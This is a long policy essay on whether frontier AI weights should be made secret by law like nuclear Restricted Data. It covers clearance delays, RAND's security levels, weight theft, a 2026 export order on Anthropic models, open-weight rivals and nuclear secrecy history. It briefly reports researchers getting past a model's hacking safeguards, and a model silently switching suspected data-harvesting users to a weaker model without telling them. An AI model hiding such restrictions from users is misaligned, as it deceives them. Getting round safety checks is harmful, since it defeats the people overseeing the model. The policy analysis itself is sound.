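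A first Top Secret clearance for a defence contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average, according to official figures that ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reported from a government advisory committee meeting. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The Q clearance is based on the same kind of investigation as Top Secret, but the Energy Department makes its own decisions, which could be faster or slower.

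GAO, the congressional watchdog, has found that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of vetting reform, gives 67 days for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations in the latest quarter. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60. Averaging all cases raises the 67-day figure to 82. The trend is at least downward, from 108 days a quarter earlier. The council's target for the whole process, from first form to final decision, is 75 days for high-risk positions.

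The vetting system could probably handle the extra work. DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending in that quarter, and the 840 people in the second row would add about half a percent to that number.

A company would often learn that a model was covered only after testing it, and everyone without a clearance would then have to stop working on it immediately, including most of the people who had built it. The first of them could return eight months later, by which time the company would probably have trained a successor, since the America First Policy Institute estimates that the best unreleased models are about two months ahead of public ones. Nobody could run a frontier laboratory this way, so companies would have to get their staff cleared well before they had a secret to protect, and the government would have to agree to vet people who did not yet need clearances. According to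 the council's incomplete data, around 80 percent of workers whom agencies vet can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, but that decision does not give them a Q clearance.

### RAND's security levels

Government rules list measures that a holder of secrets must take. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, started from the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and set out what it would take to keep each of them from stealing a model's weights. The result is the scale that most people in the field now use:

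- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who try their luck with moderate effort.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime gangs and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5 should stop the most capable states when theft of the weights is a top priority for them.

AI Frontiers describes the last group as organisations with more than a thousand staff who can spend several years hacking, recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware before it arrives, and reading clues from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. RAND interviewed 32 experts to build the scale, including 6 government security specialists and 14 staff of frontier AI companies. Its ratings of what each group can do are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and RAND notes that the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. Nobody has tested the levels against a real intelligence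 service, so SL5 is best read as a target based on expert judgement.

Meeting the nuclear rules would not put a company at any particular security level. Much of Part 1016 concerns paper documents. It specifies two opaque envelopes for mailing documents and pistols of at least 9 millimetres for armed guards, but neither measure protects against hacking. A server's security would depend on what the Energy Department requires before approving it.

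The government can provide things that no company can. Its investigators can examine an applicant's criminal and financial records, foreign contacts and past more deeply than employment law allows a private employer to. Its counterintelligence services may know which employees a foreign agency is trying to recruit. An employee who passes on Restricted Data to help a foreign state can go to prison for life, a far more serious threat than a suit for breach of contract. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists better screening among the needs of AI companies and says it may require exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

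But classified information is mostly kept in safes or on closed networks that serve a few thousand cleared people. A commercial model's weights are spread across thousands of chips that constantly process queries from the public. RAND's study assumes that frontier models need to be online almost all the time, and says this severely limits how far a company can isolate them. Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights through the connection. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Government practice offers no way to protect such a system except disconnecting it from the internet.

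The large size of model weights gives defenders an advantage that old secrecy rules had no reason to use. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief controlling a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need about 44 hours to send them out. If the company limited all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, and someone would have a fair chance of noticing. For the same reason, RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. A born-secret statute could require both measures, which would probably do more against hackers than any rule about safes.

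SL5 is still a long way off. The United States is "years away" from being able to protect frontier AI systems from hostile states, according to IFP's essay, which was written partly by people who worked on the RAND study. The essay also says that no existing facility, including the government's own, can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state. Accreditation for classified work therefore falls short of SL5 as well. IFP wants the government to start with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and then build full-scale secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

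The developers' own commitments are lower still. IFP notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI promised no specific security measures at the equivalent point. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy aimed to protect against criminals and ordinary insiders, but expressly not against states that target the company in particular. Companies revise these documents often, and some of their security may be better than they say in public. But no frontier developer appears to have claimed SL4, let alone SL5. A 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino in *After Mythos*, written after Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability, still describes most frontier companies as vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They propose technical standards for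 high-security data centres and a small pilot to find out what running a model securely would cost, which is still largely unknown.

### Models already on classified computers

Frontier models already run on classified systems. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies in 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI took the weights to Los Alamos that year, and Venado now runs on a classified network.

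The Los Alamos arrangement shows that a weapons laboratory can hold a commercial company's weights and let cleared scientists use them on secret problems. It is weak evidence that a company could do the same with its main product. Venado has a few thousand AI chips and a limited number of cleared users, and it holds one of many copies of the model. OpenAI sold access to the same model from ordinary data centres, so the secrecy protected the scientists' questions and the laboratory's data but did little to protect the weights, which a thief could have tried to steal from those data centres instead.

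In 2026 a defence official described plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data, in data centres accredited for classified work. Weights trained this way would probably be secret under existing law. The companies would need some cleared engineers, but they could leave the rest of their staff and their public models as they are.

The most practical way to run a born-secret regime for AI may be for a company to move a new model to a government site if tests show that it is weapons-capable. The company could send perhaps the 150 people in the first row of the table with the model and delete its own copies. IFP suggests that its pilot sites could serve as "emergency" secure facilities for this purpose. The arrangement would fail if many models were covered, since no government site has nearly enough chips to run them all for the public. The company might also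 struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy.

### Whether it would stop a state

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, makes the fullest argument for government standards. His *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) calls for government-audited data centres, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new kind of classification that would make both the models and the techniques behind them state secrets. This is closer to a born-secret regime than anything in *Superintelligence Strategy*, although he doesn't say that secrecy should begin automatically at creation, and he would apply it only to high-risk models. He proposes this despite having written books about the harms of excessive government secrecy.

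He argues that AI companies are strategic sites that the country still treats as ordinary businesses. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre and that Chinese-made parts created openings for spying. He also cites the prosecution of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI technology from Google, but objects that arresting spies after a theft is no use when the goal is to prevent it. According to RAND's study, at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly. Given these weaknesses, even imperfect government security would be an improvement.

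Institutions that require security clearances have still leaked secrets. AI Frontiers opens with wartime Los Alamos as an example of total secrecy, with censored contact, families behind fences and no talk of work at dinner. Yet at least three people there passed information to the Soviet Union, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and an army machinist, David Greenglass. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he took a vast number of files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and Jack Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance when he leaked documents on Ukraine. Clearance records can be stolen too. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had copied the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people. A clearance system for AI staff would create similar records of their debts, affairs and foreign relatives.

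The closest parallel to stolen weights is the CIA's loss of its hacking tools, which were also files that anyone who had them could use. An employee, Joshua Schulte, took them in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. The CIA's internal review found that he might have taken as much as 34 terabytes, probably enough to hold a frontier model. It also found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks published the files, and the reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken them without publishing them, the CIA might still not have known.

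Everyone in that unit had passed the most thorough vetting the government offers, so the failure was in the controls on people already vetted. The NSA drew a similar conclusion after Snowden. Anne Neuberger, its former chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency began to treat every individual as a possible threat, monitoring them constantly and requiring two people to approve any high-risk task. AI companies could adopt two-person approval without any new law, and some have begun to.

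The known thefts are a biased sample. They leave out the spies who gave up, and no one has measured how often uncleared technology companies lose comparable material without noticing. We can conclude from the known thefts that clearances don't make an institution safe, but not that clearances make no difference.

The better argument for government standards is that they could delay theft. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. A delay of that length would matter more for a model, because weights lose their value much faster than bomb designs, and the model would be well behind the frontier by the time a foreign service obtained it. Security that would be inadequate for a warhead design could be good enough for a model if it held for the few months that mattered. On the present evidence, the full set of nuclear rules plus strict limits on copying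 would probably keep out criminals and slow a state down, but would not reliably stop China or Russia from stealing a model it had made a top priority.

A state that failed to get the weights could also try to get the knowledge needed to make them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's five levels to the techniques behind the models, which are found in code, chat messages and people's heads. They found 44 ways to steal these techniques, and the experts they consulted rated human sources and careless staff as highly promising routes for every kind of attacker, including amateurs. At the top two levels, they expect government-standard vetting, shielded compartments, and limits on researchers' travel and conversation, some of which may be impossible without government help. A born-secret law that covered only weights would require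 none of this for the researchers who know how to train the next model, and Congress could not extend the law to those researchers without classifying a large part of AI research.

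## What secrecy would do to commercial AI products

A developer with cleared staff and an approved data centre would still have to earn money from its model, and almost none of its customers would have clearances. Part of the nuclear industry already sells to customers without clearances. Urenco, a European company, runs a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico that uses secret centrifuge designs. Power companies buy the enriched uranium and learn nothing from it about how the centrifuges work.

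A company could in principle keep an AI model's weights secret and sell its answers, much as enrichment companies keep their technology secret and sell uranium. But answers reveal far more than uranium does. A rival can train its own model on thousands of them, and a single answer might contain a weapons secret. What the public could still buy would depend on whether Congress classified the weights, the outputs, or the fact that a model has a dangerous ability.

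### One question from a customer

Suppose a chemist at a pesticide company in Toronto asks a paid chatbot why a new compound is poisonous to mammals. Her question goes to a data centre in the United States, where chips loaded with the model's weights generate an answer. A classifier checks the exchange, the answer appears on her screen, and the chatbot's developer stores a copy. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

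If only the weights are secret, a chemist who uses the model needs no clearance and can do what she likes with its answers. The company bears nearly all the burden, because it has to run the model in an approved building with cleared staff. Its hardest problem is connecting the model to public networks. Governments have devices that pass selected data between classified and public networks, but these usually handle a limited range of material, and this one would have to let millions of strangers exchange messages with the model.

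If the outputs are secret too, the answer could become classified as the model writes it. The AI company would then have sent classified information to Canada and kept a copy in its logs. To be safe, it would have to block any answer that might be classified before she saw it, which would affect many of a pesticide company's questions.

If the fact that a model has a certain capability were classified, an AI company couldn't tell a user why the model had refused her request. It also couldn't publish test results, as Anthropic did when it stated that Mythos 5 can help well-resourced attackers. The secret might leak anyway, because someone who asked enough questions could work out where the refusals began.

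Anthropic has already drawn objections by hiding a restriction from customers. When Fable 5 detected a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, it passed the question to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. When it detected signs that someone was collecting answers to train another model, it made the same switch without telling them. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch, according to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

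The Atomic Energy Act does not distinguish between these three kinds of secret, because it covers "all data" on its subjects. A law for AI could cover only the weights, which would let the chemist keep most of what she pays for. The outputs would then need some other control, such as a duty to filter them.

### Ways to keep selling a secret model

A company with a covered model would have several options, some of which it could combine.

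| Arrangement | Who could use the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | Cleared staff and government users | The company loses the revenue |
| Access for vetted partners | Organisations on an approved list | Whoever writes the list decides which firms get an advantage |
| Public version with weapons knowledge removed | Everyone | It may be worse at ordinary science, and users can supply what is missing |
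| Public version with weapons answers blocked | Everyone | The weights are still secret, and users find ways around the block |
| Service from a cleared site | Everyone, if officials allow an internet connection | Cleared sites have few chips, and the connection is a way in for thieves |

Removing weapons knowledge from a model and blocking access to it look the same to a customer but differ greatly in law. Removal changes the weights, so an agency could test the new version, find it harmless and let the company run it anywhere. Blocking restricts the service but leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so Fable 5 is a blocked version of Mythos 5. If a born-secret law covered the weights of Mythos 5, the company would have to serve all of Fable 5's users from cleared sites.

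No company appears to have done that. Companies do run frontier models on classified networks, and Anthropic says it was the first, in 2024. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). But those networks are closed, and their users have clearances.

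Vetted access has a better record. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A born-secret law that covered only model weights could allow the same arrangement without requiring security clearances for the partners' staff, provided the staff saw only the model's answers.

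### The June 2026 export order

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which unintentionally tested some of these arrangements. The government was reportedly concerned that foreign military intelligence services would use the models for hacking, not that anyone would use them to build weapons of mass destruction. The order is therefore good evidence of what happens to customers when a government suddenly restricts a commercial model, but it provides little evidence about whether restricting one would stop someone from building a weapon.

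Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to them, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A law firm's account carried by Mondaq (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might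 reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. A born-secret statute would avoid this dispute by covering the weights directly.

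The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. It says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. According to the law firm, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about customers' citizenship. A born-secret law that limited a service to American citizens would force every developer to collect this information.

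On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations.

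These dates and the terms of the letters are well documented, but the reasons behind them are less certain. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found in its own tests that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government does not appear to have published an analysis.

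Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026). Semafor reported that officials thought one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that the claim of a China motive relies on anonymous sources, and that explanations of the reversal based on commercial pressure are analysis, not official statements.

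As conditions for lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. Axios reported that Lutnick had reserved the right, in the letter of 26 June, to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

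### What customers and allies did

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already asked the administration to lift it because defenders were using the models to find vulnerabilities in their own systems.

Allied governments had little recourse. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to the National Law Review. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission announced a package on technological sovereignty. RUSI thinks the cut-off strengthened the push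 for sovereignty but doubts that it will bring genuine independence.

Rival developers saw a chance to win customers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say none of this was coincidence. That can be true only of the marketing, because training a frontier model takes much longer than a day. The announcements show that foreign buyers worried about losing access, but they don't measure lost sales, and it is too early to tell whether many customers left permanently.

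A born-secret law would give foreign customers more warning than the June letter did, but its effect on them could last longer. A licence can name a country, a company or a single employee. But Restricted Data can go abroad only under formal agreements between governments, which don't cover commercial chatbot subscriptions. Unless Congress left the outputs unclassified, the law would close the foreign market for the covered models.

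### Staff, outside researchers and investors

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped to build. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. Their conclusion is probably too strong, because many people born abroad are now citizens, and the order's definition of foreign, as quoted in Harvard Law Review, excludes permanent residents.

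A born-secret regime for AI would restrict staff access more than the export order did. A full clearance generally requires citizenship, so permanent residents, whom the order did not affect, would lose access to secret weights. Lutnick readmitted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks with one clause in a letter, but restoring access would be harder under the nuclear rules.

Secrecy would also make outside safety research harder. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. If the tested model or its dangerous answers were secret, the private testers would need clearances and the British testers would need an agreement between governments. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's hacking safeguards through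 the bug-reporting website HackerOne. If it ran a similar programme for nuclear safeguards, it would be asking members of the public to create nuclear secrets and send them in.

RUSI argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, and notes that some security researchers already don't know what kind of access companies have given them. Secrecy would reduce that access. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that existing rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. The government could clear a few testing organisations, but it would lose unexpected discoveries by others. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 problem after thousands of hours of official and private testing had either missed it or not led anyone to treat it as serious.

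The cost to investors is hard to measure. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, eleven days before the order. Insurance Journal (2026) described the controls as a possible precedent for OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Congressional Research Service quotes a critic who thought the opaque way officials reversed the controls would not help build an "investable" industry. It also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion in May, so a shutdown of less than three weeks was unlikely to ruin the company.

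In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a private letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge, according to the National Law Review. Sales resumed that summer. An AI developer could lose a larger share of its investment than Nvidia did, because a model earns most of its money before competitors catch up. Six months of secrecy with no public service might take up most of that time. Whether the government would have to pay for the loss is a separate legal question.

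### Large and small companies

Secrecy would probably favour large companies, though not in every way. Fences, guards, cleared staff and government lawyers cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The Stimson Center essay argues that restricted access already concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. RUSI is concerned that each laboratory negotiates with the government alone, and that a company officials have just blacklisted has little leverage to refuse their terms.

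The approved list for Mythos 5 also affected competition among customers. A bank or software company on the list could use the strongest available hacking model to find its own weaknesses, while a competitor not on it could not. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which organisations the government had chosen. A statute could require the government to publish its criteria and allow appeals, although a list of companies with access to secret weights would interest foreign spies.

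Most small developers train systems well below the frontier and would never have a covered model. A law that slowed the leading companies could even help these developers. It could still hurt companies with specialised models, especially in biology, and companies that build their products on weights they download for free.

### Open-weight models

A born-secret rule would make it illegal to publish the weights of a covered model, keep a copy on a public hosting site, or give one to an uncleared university laboratory. Because users can remove safeguards with further training, only a version with the weapons knowledge removed could be open to download.

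This would reverse the approach of the last American rule on weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted models with published weights, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises as a contradiction. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded. According to the National Law Review, however, the Commerce Department announced only that it would stop enforcing the rule, and the text was still in the regulations in July 2026. The department could therefore resume enforcing it without a new rule, but the existing rule would still not cover open-weight models.

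Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and an American secrecy law would be practically unenforceable against them. The dormant 2025 rule was written to cover weights trained abroad on American chips. But even if Congress did the same, no American court could make Moonshot AI in Beijing take back a file that people around the world had already downloaded.

These models are now fairly close to the American frontier. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Also in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, and Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. These results measure general ability, and nobody appears to have published a comparison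 of how much the models would help with weapons.

Chinese models are also popular. They accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, up from under 2 percent in late 2024. About 40 percent of new derived models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. The OpenRouter figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because its customers are mostly people who shop around and it leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. Still, developers who want open weights clearly have Chinese alternatives.

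If Chinese models are six to eight months behind American ones, an American ban on publishing a weapons-capable model would give governments about that much time before a Chinese company could publish something similar. That might be worthwhile if they used the time to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders. After that, the ban would mainly hurt Americans. If Congress also copied the nuclear rule that information stays classified even after it is published, an American company would have to delete a Chinese model that its German competitor could keep using.

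Just Security makes a broader version of this argument, warning that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models. This is a strong objection to banning open weights in general, but a weaker one to a narrow rule, because American companies could still publish every model below the threshold. Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks as developers of closed models do.

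The Chinese government has the means to restrain its own developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that public AI services in China must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The government also has no obvious interest in helping terrorists make biological weapons. But an American statute can't require Chinese officials to apply the same threshold, and much of their existing system deals with political content.

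### A statute or a letter

Supporters of a born-secret law could answer that the June order shows commercial AI can survive controls. Mythos 5 was back in use through vetted access within two weeks, and a public version with stronger filters returned a few days later. The order's suddenness did the most harm to customers. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls the current arrangement an "ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies may release models only if they meet standards that officials devise in secret. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and is unlikely to support a born-secret law, but a published statute would address part of his complaint.

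Members of both parties in Congress have also objected to the process. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the 2018 Act before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

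Predictable rules would probably cost companies less than sudden letters, but they don't require a born-secret law. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could use an existing category of the export rules to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. That would warn developers without making anything secret.

Companies also benefit from controls imposed by letter because the officials who imposed them can lift them as soon as they are satisfied. Nvidia's sales and Fable 5's both resumed this way, without a court order, although the National Law Review claims that officials can block a product instantly but that restoring it takes a lawsuit. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Anthropic would have needed a formal declassification decision, with no deadline for making it.

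A formal decision would at least be harder to reverse. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, and the order came three days after the launch. Officials have long understood the nuclear law to bar them from reclassifying Restricted Data once they have declassified it. If the same applied to AI, a company could promise customers that a cleared model would stay on sale, but officials would also be slower to clear models because they couldn't reverse the decision.

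## What happened when private nuclear research became secret

The Atomic Energy Act has made a few private companies' own research secret, and other companies have built businesses on secrets the government shared with them. Their history is the best available evidence of how AI companies might fare under a born-secret law. Apart from the 1979 case over the hydrogen bomb article, officials nearly always got what they wanted by asking.

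### Power reactors

The access permits of 1955 let companies read the government's secret reports on reactors, then design reactors and sell them or the electricity the reactors generated. The companies could not own the enriched uranium in the reactors until a 1964 law allowed it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report* records a growing number of requests for classified information and three construction permits for power reactors.

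Most companies didn't need the permits for long. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that the Commission began to declassify most civilian reactor technology in April 1955, the month it set up the permits. By February 1957 it had decided to release some technology from its military reactors too. The Energy Department later said that all its information on civilian nuclear power had been declassified by 1959. That may be why so few companies have held permits since.

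The government relaxed this secrecy within about five years because it wanted a nuclear industry. By January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified, even though, as Quist points out, the same technology can separate plutonium for bombs.

### Gas centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In the late 1950s, much of the research was open. The Commission paid Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed centrifuges for the Soviet Union while its prisoner, to reproduce his machine in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. West Germany and the Netherlands had open commercial programmes, and at least one American company, Thor-Westcliffe, planned to build an experimental plant to test whether the process could be profitable.

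In February 1960 the contractor Union Carbide warned that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant for weapons. The Commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that anyone could still control the technology but thought it was "worth trying". *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States persuaded the British, Dutch and West Germans to classify new centrifuge work in 1960 and 1961. The Germans worried that secrecy would make their programme look military. Details of the talks leaked, and a front-page New York Times story in October 1960 helped make the centrifuge better known around the world.

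American companies with access permits could still do centrifuge research, and four did. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked them to stop. All four complied, according to Quist, which left them with research they could neither continue nor publish. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearances for centrifuge information, while 20,000 had them for gaseous diffusion, the older method of enrichment.

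The Commission had good reason to fear the spread of centrifuges. But it was also the main Western seller of enriched uranium, and the four companies could have become its competitors, so it's hard to tell how much each motive mattered. The Commission later changed its mind about private enrichment. Its minutes record a plan under which companies that used its technology to enrich uranium would pay it 3 percent of their revenue as a royalty.

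Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany also kept their centrifuges secret, but they formed a company, Urenco, to build a business from them. In 1974 they moved some of the technology into a less strict category of secrecy to help sell it. The United States did something similar in 1978 to cut the cost of building its own plant in Ohio, then cancelled the plant in 1985. Urenco's plant in New Mexico is still running. Secrecy alone can't explain the difference, because the European governments backed their industry and the American government had told its companies to stop.

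### KMS Fusion

KMS Fusion, a company in Michigan, wanted to generate electricity by fusing small amounts of fuel with lasers. Its founder, Kip Siegel, was a physics entrepreneur and a University of Michigan professor. He worked with Keith Brueckner, a former weapons physicist who was consulting for Siegel's parent company while holding a classified government contract. In an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled that once Siegel realised what they had found, he went to the Commission's headquarters and told its director of classification.

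The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) classified calculations and experiments on laser compression as Secret Restricted Data. In May 1971 the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote to the Commission that there was a "wide diversity of opinion" on how to classify the technology (Atomic Energy Commission, 1971). Livermore had its own laser fusion programme, so the Commission was taking advice about a private company from one of that company's rivals.

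KMS got the Commission's approval to continue, and Siegel sold patents and other companies to pay for the work. Brueckner filed patents. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that these patents led the government to declassify the earliest work of John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist who had been working on laser fusion in secret. *KMS Fusion* (2015), a LastTechAge blog post and a weaker source, claims that Brueckner could publish only after officials had let Nuckolls do so. If that is true, secrecy protected the government scientist's claim to being first, whether or not officials intended it.

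In 1974 KMS announced that it had briefly produced fusion with a laser, which Time reported the company called a "definitive step" towards controlling fusion. Siegel died the next year, and KMS eventually fell apart. Wellerstein says the company had some success, but much less than Brueckner had promised. KMS never had a power station to sell, but neither has anyone else who has tried laser fusion, so secrecy was probably not why it failed.

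It is still unclear which parts of the company's work were secret. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the Energy Department's classification office, told Secrecy News that he recalled officials treating some of the company's technology as classified. He also said that Wikipedia's account of the case is "inaccurate in many ways".

### SILEX

The best-documented case involves Silex Systems, an Australian company that began developing a laser method of enriching uranium in 1992. In 1996 the American enrichment company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), published on 26 June, announced that the Energy Secretary had classified some of the privately generated information about the process as Restricted Data. The notice doesn't describe that information.

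An official called the process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). USEC had little reason to object, because it had belonged to the government until 1998 and still leased its enrichment plants from the Energy Department.

The owners could still license the process to approved partners and, if it worked, sell enriched uranium. USEC dropped the process in 2003. General Electric took it up in 2006, and its enrichment venture received a licence for a plant in North Carolina in 2012 but never built it. Weak demand for enriched uranium after the Fukushima accident was probably a bigger reason than secrecy.

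Another official told Secrecy News that the government had classified at least one private invention before SILEX, a different laser enrichment technology. He also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Commission told anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to notify it, so that it could advise them on classification. In practice, then, the government relied on inventors to come forward, as Brueckner had.

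Some officials who ran the system had doubts about this power. In 1990 the Energy Department ordered a review of its rules for Restricted Data. Quist reports that the review's working group, led by the department's classification office, wanted to keep the category but remove privately generated information from it. Congress did not make that change. After criticism from public interest groups, the department instead adopted its signature requirement in 1998.

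### The Princeton student

John Aristotle Phillips was a third-year physics student in 1976 when he designed a nuclear bomb for a term paper supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson. Some popular accounts say that the FBI confiscated the paper or that the government classified it.

There is little evidence that Phillips's paper was classified. Quist lists the main disputes over private nuclear information, from a 1950 Scientific American article to the 1979 case, and does not mention Phillips. No official decision about the paper appears to be public. Phillips published a book about the episode in 1978, and the government did not prosecute him. The FBI could have taken a copy of the paper without anyone classifying it. None of this is conclusive, because the department did not have to announce classification decisions until 1998.

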